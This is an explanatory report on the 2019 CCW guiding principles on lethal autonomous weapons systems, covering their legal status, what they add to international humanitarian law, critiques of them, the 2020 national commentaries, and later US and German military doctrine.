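# What the 2019 Guiding Principles on Autonomous Weapons Changed

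## What did states agree in Geneva in 2019, and is it binding?

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, endorsed eleven short guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems in Geneva in November 2019. These systems can attack without a person choosing each target. The principles are not legally binding. States that wanted a ban on such weapons and states that wanted no new rules both accepted the text, which explains much of its wording.

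An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human doing so. CCW documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. One example is Israel's Harpy, a small armed drone in service since the 1990s. It circles over an area, detects emissions from enemy radars and dives into one of them. A person decides whether to launch it and where to send it, but nobody chooses which radar it attacks.

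States have always found it hard to say which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons systems. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reports that most delegations at the 2019 talks wanted to focus on the functions of selecting and engaging targets, and accepted that autonomy is a matter of degree. Russia objected that autonomy was not a defining feature, since many weapons already in use have it. The principles avoid the problem by referring to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" without defining the phrase.

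Any weapon a state uses in armed conflict already falls under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, also requires the protocol's parties to check, before a new weapon enters service, whether using it would break international law. This check is usually called a legal review.

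### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW itself contains general provisions, and the restrictions on particular weapons are in five protocols annexed to it. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war.

Any party to the convention may propose a new protocol on a type of conventional weapon that the existing protocols do not cover, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A conference of the parties must then adopt the protocol, and each state decides whether to accept it. The protocol enters into force for the states that have accepted it six months after the twentieth acceptance. The depositary's status page, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, lists 128 parties to the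 convention, but not all of them have accepted every protocol. The United States ratified the convention in 1995 but accepted the incendiary weapons protocol only in January 2009.

Adoption is the hard stage because the CCW works by consensus, which in practice means that a single country can block a proposal (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The legal basis for this is weaker than most delegates assume. Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute pointed out in Disarmament Insight (2011) that the word "consensus" appears neither in the convention's article on new protocols nor in the rules of procedure. Article 8 provides only that parties shall adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote.

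The parties had not voted because they could not agree on how to vote, according to *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021). UN lawyers advised in 1995 that this failure to agree had set no rule and that the conference was free to choose another procedure. Rosert proposes a two-thirds majority. The parties have still kept to consensus, and the mandate of the experts' group on autonomous weapons explicitly required it to work and adopt its report by consensus.

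Two episodes show how the rule works. Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, reported that most delegations that spoke about incendiary weapons at the November 2019 meeting condemned them or voiced concern, but two countries kept the subject off the next year's agenda. At the November 2026 review conference, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Rosert notes that after the CCW failed to agree on stricter rules, willing states set up the separate negotiations that produced the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

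### From expert talks to eleven principles

CCW parties decided in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, a review conference set up a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is open to every party, and observers and non-governmental organisations also attend.

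That first year's report already contained parts of the later principles, the points on which nobody disagreed. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the report's conclusions: IHL applies fully to all weapons, states remain responsible for what they deploy, and the group's work should not hamper civilian research.

The GGE met twice in 2018, in April and August, with the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill in the chair. Its report, the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), listed ten statements, lettered (a) to (j), under the heading "Possible Guiding Principles". The report also recorded states' disagreement over what to do next, which the ten principles did not resolve. Some states had proposed a binding instrument and others a political declaration. Other proposals concerned better application of existing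 law, including legal reviews, and there was also a view that no further legal measures were needed.

In 2019 the GGE had seven official days instead of ten, though the new chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three days of informal sessions. The group kept the wording of the ten existing principles but dropped "possible" from the label "possible guiding principles". It also added a new principle on human-machine interaction as letter (c), so the old (c) to (j) became (d) to (k). Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin connect the addition with the growing attention to human control over these weapons.

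The United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) mentions a June paper that proposed several points as possible new principles, but states agreed on only one new principle that year. In the same session, the United States had the stand-alone phrase "human control" removed from the group's report. The last sitting ran until 3:08 a.m., according to Acheson's *While a few countries control the CCW* (2019).

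The GGE could only make recommendations to the annual meeting of the parties, which made the decision. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), a record kept by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, states that 91 countries attended the meeting, held on 13–15 November 2019. Thirty states had by then called for a prohibition. Russia and the United States opposed both a legally binding instrument and a political one, arguing that existing law was enough. Delegates negotiated the final report behind closed doors, a departure from normal CCW practice to which several governments objected. LeGrone, in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW*, reports that the parties adopted the report by consensus "after considerable debate", endorsing the principles but not agreeing to start work on a legal instrument. The principles appear in Annex III of the United Nations' *Final report*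 (2019), document CCW/MSP/2019/9.

Paraphrased, and under their original letters, the eleven principles are these:

- **(a)** IHL applies in full to all weapons, including any autonomous ones.
- **(b)** Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can hand accountability to a machine; this goes for the weapon's whole life cycle.
- **(c)** Interaction between people and machines should ensure lawful use, and its form and extent should depend on the circumstances and on what the weapon can do.
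- **(d)** States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, partly by keeping them within a responsible human chain of command.
- **(e)** States must determine, as their legal obligations require, whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.
- **(f)** States that develop or buy such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risks of terrorist acquisition and of proliferation.
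- **(g)** Designers, developers, testers and users of new weapons technology should assess its risks and reduce them.
- **(h)** States should consider how these technologies might help in complying with IHL.
- **(i)** Policymakers should not treat the technologies as if they were human.
- **(j)** CCW discussions and measures should not hold back peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- **(k)** The CCW, which tries to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns, is an appropriate framework for the subject.

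### What endorsement does in law

The principles are not binding, because they are only an annex to a meeting report. The parties can use such a report to settle their own business, such as how many days the GGE will meet and who will chair it, but the CCW requires a protocol or amendment to place new legal duties on their armed forces. No state proposed the principles as a protocol, the November meeting did not adopt them as one, and no government had anything to ratify or accept afterwards.

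The principles could have legal effect in one indirect way, as an agreement on how to interpret the CCW. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements among its parties about its meaning, and a decision taken by consensus at a meeting of the parties can count as such an agreement. The principles are unlikely to qualify, because most of them concern IHL in general or the conduct of future talks, and hardly any interprets an article of the CCW. States also put a caveat at the top of the text.

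That reservation is in the opening paragraph, where the group affirms the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". In diplomatic usage, the phrase means that accepting a text does not weaken a state's position in later negotiations. Mexico could accept principle (h), on the possible legal benefits of autonomous technology, and still demand a ban. The United States could accept principle (b), on human responsibility, without conceding that a treaty should spell out what responsibility requires. Because every party could veto any line, the eleven principles probably could not have passed without such a clause. The clause also makes it hard to argue that a state accepted a new rule by endorsing the principles.

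Under the opening paragraph, international law and ethical perspectives "should guide the continued work of the Group", which also makes the GGE the addressee. *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation named after the legal review provision, infers that states meant the principles to guide further work, not to be its product. Principles (i) and (j) support that reading, since both refer to "potential policy measures" as something still to come. So does the mandate the parties gave the GGE in November 2019, which was to consider the principles, its earlier conclusions, and further legal, technological and military work, and to use them all as a basis for recommendations. Some delegations wanted the principles to have a wider use. The chair's summary records a discussion of putting them into practice at the national level, which makes sense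 only if they are also meant for defence ministries.

Some of the content does bind states, because it restates obligations they already have under other law. A commander who uses a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians violates IHL, and would do so even without principle (a). A party to Additional Protocol I that skips a legal review breaches Article 36 of that treaty, with or without principle (e). The wording reflects these existing obligations fairly closely. Principles (b), (d) and (e) use "must", and the last two refer expressly to existing international law. Principles (c) and (f) to (j) use "should", while (a) and (k) are plain statements.

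### The same text as a political declaration

Before the November meeting, the principles had already appeared in a declaration on autonomous weapons by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a loose grouping of governments that France and Germany were promoting in support of a rules-based international order. Foreign ministers from France, Germany, Canada, Chile, Mexico and dozens of other countries endorsed the declaration at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2019. Wareham and Kantack call this the first time that so many high-level representatives had acknowledged the problem.

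The declaration is a few paragraphs long, with the eleven principles attached. The Alliance for Multilateralism used it to urge states to help the GGE develop a "normative and operational framework", to promote the principles' "worldwide application" and to work on their "further elaboration and expansion". The attached text is almost identical to the GGE's and keeps the "without prejudice" clause. Principle (c) differs slightly, referring to the use of "emerging technologies" where the GGE's version refers to weapons systems based on them.

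France and Germany presented this as a political declaration, which they had earlier promised to work for. Article 36 criticised the new framing for letting the two governments argue that they had kept their word while the content stayed the same. That criticism seems right legally, since a political declaration is no more binding than an annex to a report, but a little harsh politically. Ministers had asked all states to apply the principles, which went further than the GGE's own opening paragraph. They had done so together even though France opposed negotiating new law and Chile and Mexico wanted a ban. But the declaration did not settle the matter inside the CCW, where Ireland, Italy and Switzerland were still speaking in favour of a political declaration in November.

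### How a non-binding text can matter

A non-binding norm is an agreed statement of how states or companies should behave that creates no legal obligation. It can still have effects, most immediately on vocabulary. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin trace the GGE's 2019 agenda to the principles. The item on challenges to IHL came from the opening paragraph, and the item on the human element in the use of force came from principle (b). Delegations were therefore discussing the same headings, even though they disagreed about most other things.

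The principles can also influence states by creating expectations. A government that has endorsed human responsibility for the use of weapons invites awkward questions if it later fields a weapon for which no commander will take responsibility. Other governments, parliaments and campaigners can quote the principles back at it, though no court can enforce them. Rosert makes the related argument that regular exposure to certain arguments in the CCW leads opponents of a norm to adjust their positions gradually.

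Finally, negotiators can turn agreed language into law, and a later protocol could borrow the principles' wording. Some delegations in 2019 already wanted a political declaration based on the principles, which might lead to a code of conduct. Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. An endorsed principle may help show that belief, but one that states adopted "without prejudice" is weak evidence.

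Governments and companies have since relied on the same kind of instrument for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations, and the safety commitments companies made at Seoul are all voluntary.

It is hard to show that any of these texts had an effect. Australia and the United States had described their national policies on autonomous weapons to the GGE before the parties endorsed anything, so a later policy that resembles the principles may not result from them. Four tests help distinguish influence from coincidence: whether the later document or decision cites the norm (though a citation alone may be only a courtesy), contains something new, lacks another sufficient explanation, and requires the actor to give something up.

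## What do the eleven principles ask for that the law did not already require?

The eleven principles add little to what the law already required. Principles (a) and (e) and most of (d) restate existing law. Principles (b), (c), (f) and (g) describe conduct that the law did not specify, but in terms so general that almost any armed force could claim to comply. Principle (h) is based on the assumption that the technology can help armed forces obey the law, and (i), (j) and (k) are advice to the diplomats. These distinctions matter for tracing the principles' effects, since a defence ministry that does what the law already required has not changed its conduct because of them.

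### Law that already applied

Principle (a) adds nothing to international humanitarian law, whose rules apply regardless of the technology in a weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the parties as having "reaffirmed" this in 2019. The ICRC thinks existing rules already prohibit some autonomous weapons altogether.

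The United States puts more weight on (a). Its 2020 statement to the GGE, *Agenda item 5(a)*, called it the "foundational premise" and argued that states must understand how IHL applies before they can carry out (b), (c), (d), (e) and (h). That is true, but on this reading (a) just refers states to the law. A commander who wants to know whether a drone may search a valley for tanks on its own has to look in the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

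Principle (e) repeats, almost word for word, the legal review duty in Additional Protocol I. Governments disagree about whether states outside the protocol have this duty. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) reject the duty as customary law, although the US military does review its weapons. The ICRC derives a duty to check weapons from the general obligation to respect IHL, which binds every party to an armed conflict. Principle (e) is compatible with both positions because it opens with the words "In accordance with States' obligations under international law", and it adds no new obligation under either.

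Most of principle (d) also restates existing law. It calls for accountability "in accordance with applicable international law" and for a responsible chain of command, and Additional Protocol I already requires armed forces to have a responsible command and a disciplinary system. The only addition is accountability for developing a weapon. IHL has far more rules for people who plan and carry out attacks than for engineers, but (d) does not identify who should answer for development, or to whom.

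### Conduct in general terms

Principle (b) is the hardest to classify. Its statement that nobody can transfer accountability to machines is existing law, since IHL binds people, states and armed groups. Its second sentence goes a little beyond that law by extending human responsibility to the weapon's "entire life cycle", which includes design and testing. No general rule of IHL requires a state to assign responsibility at each of those stages. A lawyer who reads "responsibility" only as legal liability could reasonably classify (b) as a restatement of existing law.

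Under principle (c), interaction between people and machines should ensure that weapons are used lawfully. This is an addition, because the law already required lawful use but left each state to decide how to achieve it. No other principle addresses how people and weapons should work together. Principle (c) does not specify how much interaction a weapon needs, or when. It allows interaction to "take various forms" at "various stages", so an operator's choice of when and where to launch a Harpy might be enough.

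IHL does not specifically address some of the security and proliferation issues in principle (f), as the US commentaries note. But the principle only requires states to consider these issues, and a state could arguably meet that requirement by holding one meeting about data spoofing.

Principle (g) is wider, since it calls for risk assessments and mitigation for "any weapons systems". A legal review determines whether a weapon is lawful, while a risk assessment can also find problems in a lawful weapon, such as misidentifying vehicles in heavy rain. The principle does not list the risks to assess or set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

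### A claim about benefits and advice for the talks

On its face, principle (h) only asks states to consider using these technologies "in upholding compliance with IHL". But that makes sense only if the technologies can help states comply, which was in dispute. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Russia and the United States expected autonomy to improve the application of IHL, for instance through greater precision, while Brazil, Chile and Pakistan thought it could undermine the law.

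The last three principles concern the negotiations. A ministry drafting rules for its own forces could make some use of (i), which warns against treating machines as human, but it has nothing to implement under (j), on peaceful technology, or (k), on the CCW as a framework.

### What the text leaves out

None of the eleven principles names a forbidden weapon. Principle (e) comes closest, but it refers to prohibitions that exist elsewhere in international law. The principles also do not limit where, for how long or against what a state may use an autonomous weapon. They set no deadlines and do not require any state to report on what it has done.

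CCW parties have written such provisions before. Their protocol on blinding lasers bans a defined weapon, and their amended protocol on mines requires annual reports. The later drafts on autonomous weapons are also more specific than the principles. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises the weapon, and the July 2026 draft contains prohibitions that the ICRC (2026) wants states to keep.

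The principles are less strict than ordinary military practice. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. A state could abandon all of these practices and still comply with the text of the principles, as long as it obeyed IHL.

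### The Article 36 critique

In his commentary for Article 36, Richard Moyes went through the text paragraph by paragraph and found little of substance in it, though not all of his comments were hostile.

| Principle | What it adds to existing law | Article 36's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) IHL applies | Nothing | Adds nothing and leaves out human rights law |
| (b) Human responsibility | Attention to the whole life cycle | Useful to affirm, though arguably obvious |
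| (c) Human-machine interaction | A means of ensuring lawful use | Useful, but only as a placeholder |
| (d) Accountability | A mention of development | Some use against claims that autonomy must create an "accountability gap" |
| (e) Legal review | Nothing | Adds nothing of value |
| (f) Security and proliferation | Issues to consider | Fits any weapon; the mention of terrorists sets a bad precedent |
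| (g) Risk assessment | A general commitment to assess and reduce risks | Perhaps the only principle that opens productive ground |
| (h) Help with compliance | A disputed claim | Mainly a political counter to critics of the technology |
| (i) No anthropomorphism | Drafting advice | Probably a useful reminder |
| (j) Peaceful uses | Drafting advice | Reflects an exaggerated fear |
| (k) The CCW as framework | A view about venue | Ends the text on a "flat note of insecurity" |

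No state had argued that IHL did not apply, so in Moyes's view principle (a) rebutted a straw man, while the harder question of which body of law applies where dropped out of the discussion. Human rights law matters a good deal outside armed conflict, such as when police use a weapon. This criticism is mostly fair. Principles (c), (d) and (h) refer to other "applicable" law, but no principle mentions human rights.

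In his comments on (b) and (d), Moyes argues that an officer can be accountable for a weapon, because he is in the chain of command, without being reasonably responsible for what it does. This happens if his superiors have authorised the weapon to operate with so much freedom that he could not have foreseen or prevented the harm. His armed force would still formally comply with both principles. Moyes also fears that armed forces will gradually spread accountability and responsibility so widely through their procedures that no one holds either, and the principles offer no way to detect this.

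Moyes calls (c) a placeholder because it ties human-machine interaction to legal compliance but gives little guidance on either. "Operational context" might mean a particular mission, or only that the navy will use the weapon at sea. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) made the same criticism and suggested what to add, including limits on the duration and area of an operation and on the types of target, and enough time for the operator to deliberate. The United States' list had testing, training and clear user interfaces, but no limits on time, area or targets. Both lists are compatible with (c), which supports Moyes's view that it gives little guidance.

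Moyes was interested in principle (g) because of its casual wording. Unlike (e), it has no opening clause that limits it to obligations states already have. He thought the assessments it calls for could cover sources of unpredictability within a weapon, and also harm that accumulates over many attacks, which IHL does not cover because its rules apply to each attack individually. This is a generous reading of one loose sentence, and a ministry could equally point to the safety tests it already runs and declare (g) satisfied.

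### What supporters of the principles replied

Supporters valued the agreement itself. The chair's summary from the GGE on LAWS (2019) described the group's results as advancing knowledge and common understanding. In 2024 the United States still listed the principles among conclusions that reflected the consensus of a diverse group of states.

The case is strongest for principle (b), that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Russia, the United States, India and Pakistan have all endorsed it, and even Moyes saw some use in affirming it. But Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin found that states could not agree on the harder questions of what kind of human control a weapon needs at each stage and whether existing IHL is clear enough.

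The argument over (h) is about whether the benefit is real. Moyes objected that commanders can always comply with IHL, if necessary by not attacking, so they do not need new technology to comply. He also thought "upholding" implied that armed forces already comply. He would accept the narrower claim that some technologies may pose less risk to civilians than existing weapons. The United States' *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), another statement to the GGE, defended (h) as recognising that the technology can uphold compliance, and argued that seizing such opportunities can matter as much as minimising risks. The US commentaries give the example of munitions that home in on a target selected by a human operator.

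A munition like that can spare civilians by missing less often, but it cannot correct a bad choice of target. The American example therefore supports principle (h) less well than it supports the narrower claim that Moyes was willing to accept. It also provides little evidence about weapons that find targets their operators did not know about.

In the same statement, the United States rejected the view that the principles were only meant to guide the GGE, and called (f) and (g) an "excellent starting point" for addressing humanitarian and security challenges. If that is right, it is fair to look for the principles' effects in defence ministries.

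### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures how law-like an international arrangement is on three scales. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds states, so that international law governs what happens if they break it. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define what states must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The scales are independent. For example, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority.

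The principles rank near the bottom of the scale of legal obligation, with recommendations and with norms from bodies that have no power to make law. The very bottom is for instruments that expressly deny any intention to create legal obligations, which the principles do not do. Principles (b), (d) and (e) use the word "must", but this does not raise their rank, because whatever legal force they have comes from other law.

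The principles are also imprecise, though to varying degrees. Principle (e) is the most precise, because someone with access to a ministry's files could establish whether it had reviewed a weapon. Principle (c) resembles the traffic rule "do not drive recklessly", which Abbott and colleagues contrast with a speed limit. Domestic courts can make such a vague standard more exact, case by case, but no court does so for (c). Principles (f) and (h) are the least precise, because an outsider can hardly tell whether a government has "considered" something.

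The principles delegate almost no authority. No court, inspectorate or secretariat has authority to interpret them or check how states apply them. The GGE is a forum for negotiations, which is the lowest level of delegation on the scale for making and implementing rules. Each state therefore judges its own compliance, which makes the principles' imprecision more serious than it would be in a domestic statute.

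A low score on all three scales puts the principles in the same category as the Group of Seven and the balance of power. They may still have had an effect. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out of their definition, and they point out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was only minimally legalised before a binding covenant followed it. A soft text's influence may also work against a treaty. In *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) treat soft and hard law as possible antagonists as well as complements.

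### Four tests of effect

States also comply with rules for reasons unrelated to the rules' legal status, such as reputation or the hope that others will reciprocate, so it is hard to identify why they comply. The four tests of effect help avoid mistakes about cause when any later document or decision looks like a result of the principles.

The citation test is whether the document or decision refers to the principles. It is needed because similar wording does not prove influence. Two ministries that work from the same treaties will write similar sentences about the chain of command, even if neither has read the Geneva text. Officials also borrow without acknowledgement, so when a citation is missing, influence is unproven but still possible. Drafts or interviews may provide the evidence.

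The novelty test compares the document with what the same government or company did before, to avoid counting a quotation as a change or crediting the principles with a policy that predates them. The United States' commentary on principle (f), for example, cites a Pentagon directive that requires anti-tamper mechanisms and information security in autonomous weapons. The directive closely matches the principle, but the Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, seven years before the endorsement. If one text influenced the other, the directive influenced the principle.

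The third test is whether something other than the principles would have been enough to cause a new practice. A state might begin legal reviews in 2021 because it has just joined Additional Protocol I, because an ally insists on them, or because one of its own missiles has hit a fishing boat. This test is usually the hardest to apply because it depends on what would have happened without the principles.

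The fourth test is whether the government gave something up. A government that changes its behaviour usually gives up money, time, a weapon it wanted or a negotiating position. Without this test, a new paragraph about human responsibility would count as much as a cancelled purchase. The principles can have real influence without a government giving up much, as when negotiators adopt a shared vocabulary, but in those cases they have changed the wording without yet constraining anyone.

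Suppose an invented country, Norvia, has been a party to Additional Protocol I since 1990 and publishes a policy on autonomous weapons in 2022. The policy's foreword quotes principle (b). The policy requires a legal review of every new weapon and a control that lets the operator halt an attack. It also requires suppliers to test their sensors against false radar signals before the ministry signs a contract, and an internal memo cites principle (f) as the reason for this test.

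The foreword passes only the citation test. Norvia has carried out the legal reviews since 1990, so they are not new. The halt control is new and expensive, but Norvia's main ally had already required it for joint exercises, which is enough to explain it. The sensor test is a stronger case, because the memo cites principle (f), Norvia had no such test before, and nobody else had asked for one. It also delays the purchase of a ship-defence gun by eight months while the manufacturer repairs a fault. The principles probably did change something here, unless the navy had been planning the same test since somebody spoofed one of its ships in 2018.

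## Did military doctrine change because of the principles?

Military doctrine on autonomous weapons changed after November 2019, but the principles probably caused little of the change. The United States, Britain and NATO all issued new or revised policies between 2021 and 2024. Where these policies resemble the principles, they mostly repeat positions that governments already held. Much of the new material came from a separate effort to write ethical rules for military AI. The principles had a clearer effect on what governments told one another, because they prompted about thirty states to describe their policies in writing in 2020.

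### The 2020 call for commentaries

In 2020, a new GGE chair, the Latvian ambassador Janis Karklins, asked for papers on the "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level". This was the nearest thing to a reporting round on the principles. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which quotes the request, says he also asked for recommendations on the "normative and operational framework", the GGE's name for whatever it would eventually propose. A government could therefore reply by describing what its armed forces did or by arguing about what the GGE should do next.

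The pandemic made the written replies more important. The GGE lost its June session, and commentaries were due by 1 August, according to *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a page by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. Germany held an online forum in April to continue discussion of the principles. *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum* (2020), also by Reaching Critical Will, reports that more than 300 people from 70 countries registered. The GGE met in September, partly by video link and without Russia, which wanted to wait until everyone could meet in person.

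Counts of the replies differ. Bruun (2021), in a chapter for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, counted 23 papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society groups. Minor (2020), in *'Autonomous' weapons*, a commentary for Article 36, counted 30 from states. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 28 commentaries, 24 of them from individual states. The list includes all five permanent members of the Security Council, as well as Israel, Cuba and Mauritius, but not South Korea or Turkey, whose companies make weapons with autonomous functions. Only about a quarter of the CCW's parties replied in their own name, even counting those that signed a joint paper.

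Karklins summarised the replies in a working paper, "Commonalities in national commentaries on guiding principles", which UNODA dates to 1 September 2020. Bruun lists the six points of agreement that he found:

- IHL applies to these weapons and regulates their use.
- The principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle.
- States need to do more work on what type and extent of human involvement or control the law requires.
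- States need national measures to ensure lawful use.
- Legal reviews must pay particular attention to what is unusual about the technology.
- The CCW is still the right forum.

The first and last of these repeat principles (a) and (k). The points on the life cycle and on legal reviews go a little further than the 2019 text, which mentions the life cycle only in some principles and has no special instructions for reviewing autonomous weapons. The point about national measures is the closest to doctrine, but it left governments free to choose them. Karklins also recorded agreement that a state could put human control into practice through various steps.

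He also found disagreement about the purpose of the principles. Finland and France thought states could already apply them at home, while the Non-Aligned Movement thought the principles needed more work. At the September session, Chile and Switzerland complained that states shared too little information about their legal reviews and asked them to share more.

The replies were more specific than the principles. Minor found that at least fourteen commentaries mentioned limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and at least fourteen mentioned technical features such as supervision, recall or self-destruction. More than ten discussed whether users can predict what a weapon will do. Switzerland suggested that the types of object a weapon may attack should depend on the environment it operates in. None of this is in the 2019 text. Minor warned, though, that a government that mentions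 a measure does not necessarily support a rule requiring it.

The exercise improved the talks. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Commonalities, CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), Bonnie Docherty told the GGE that it had "led to more substantive discussions" that week, although she did not see the principles as an end in themselves. Better discussion in Geneva is a real effect, but it is different from a change in the orders and manuals that soldiers follow.

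### What governments reported

The United States sent an eleven-page commentary that took the principles one at a time. Under principle (c), on human-machine interaction, it proposed that a weapon's controls should be easy for trained operators to understand, give traceable feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Pentagon officials had written the same three requirements, in nearly the same words, into Directive 3000.09 in 2012. A footnote in the commentary cites the directive as the source for American practice on the subject.

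Much of the rest is also existing practice. To show how armed forces ensure accountability under principle (d), the commentary lists a clear chain of command, military discipline, procedures for reporting possible violations, and investigations. Its examples of precautions include shells that self-destruct in flight and torpedoes that sink if they miss. American officials were sensibly offering their own methods to other states as good practice, so what they presented in Geneva came from existing American doctrine.

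Canada also commented on all eleven principles. Its commentary is undated and does not appear on Reaching Critical Will's list of the 2020 replies, so Canada may have written it later. The answers rely heavily on Canada's permanent legal review of all weapons. Canada cites this review as the way it applies principle (a), as the first way it ensures human involvement under (c), and as its whole answer to (e). Its reply on principle (f), which covers hacking, theft and proliferation, only refers back to the review.

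This last answer does not fit the question very well, because a lawful drone can still be easy to steal or to fool with a false signal. Canadian reviewers may well look at such problems, since the reviews have technical elements and capture risks in deployment, according to the commentary on principle (g). But the commentary mentions no procedure that Canada introduced because of (f).

Canada's paper is most distinctive for rejecting "fully autonomous" weapons, which it defines as leaving no room for appropriate human involvement. Canada wants an international ban on them. That position cannot come from the principles, which prohibit nothing. It matches Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's December 2019 instruction to his foreign minister to work for such a ban. The paper uses "appropriate human involvement" to cover both human judgement and human control, and applies it to many stages, from research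 and procurement to target selection and reports after an attack. This list may draw partly on the life-cycle wording in principles (b) and (c), but it describes how Canada wants its forces to work and does not announce any change.

When asked about national practice, Brazil reported no military rule of its own and responded mostly with proposals for the GGE. Its roadmap, reprinted in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, sets out four "paths" and assigns several principles to each. States would share their directives and rules of engagement, a network of lawyers would look for gaps in the law, engineers and companies would attend conferences on IHL standards, and ministries would appoint contact points. The goal was a new CCW protocol. Brazil expected that openness about national practice would give states the confidence they needed to write international law.

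### Germany's missing doctrine

Germany was among the governments that did the most for the principles. It had promoted them with France through the Alliance for Multilateralism, and its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, described them as a foundation for regulating autonomous weapons, according to the German Foreign Office. In 2020 Germany submitted a report about its online forum and joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland and others in a shared commentary. It also submitted its own commentary, which UNODA dates to 24 June.

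According to Minor's notes on the replies, the German commentary connected lawful use with the operator's understanding of the weapon and raised the need for systems whose behaviour people can explain. It also accepted that the right level of control depends on the weapon and the situation. At the September session, German delegates suggested looking at the accountability of designers and developers, and recommended rigorous testing and user training. These are reasonable elaborations of principles (b), (c) and (d), and Germany is a good place to look for any change in military doctrine that came from endorsing the principles.

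The German government's 2018 coalition agreement had already rejected autonomous weapons "beyond the control of humans", according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020), but the government had no official definition of control. In March 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow's *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* urged it to define "human control", for example in a strategic document, before asking other countries to outlaw such weapons.

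Three years later Germany still had no national position on autonomous weapons. SWP (2022), the Berlin institute that had published Dahlmann and Dickow's paper, suggested that one reason might be disagreement between the foreign and defence ministries. It added that Germany preferred to reach agreement with partners such as the United States, France and the Netherlands before acting. In 2025 Germany told the UN that it remained "fully aligned" with NATO's principles on AI, which it had helped to write. Table.Briefings' *AI guidelines* (2026) reported that the defence ministry's own AI guidelines, which cover human oversight of autonomous systems, became public only in May 2026, after years of work.

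That was six and a half years after the endorsement. The principles may have helped the people inside the ministry who wanted guidelines, but they did not create enough pressure to settle a disagreement between two ministries, even in a country whose diplomats were asking other countries to apply them.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American policy on the subject. The 2012 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It relies on realistic testing, training, legal review and a special approval procedure, and does not require a person to approve each attack. Under that procedure, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and again before the forces receive them. Some types are exempt from the procedure,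 including supervised systems that protect a crewed ship or a base from sudden missile attacks.

The word "judgment" is deliberate, because American delegates have long resisted "human control" as a legal standard. In September 2020 the United States told the GGE that IHL does not require human control as such, and that its aim is instead to make the use of weapons consistent with distinction, proportionality and precautions. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time of an attack, and then have no further control over it.

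The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The new version kept the sentence on human judgement and the double approval, and set up a working group to help officials with the approval procedure. It also required any AI in these weapons to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

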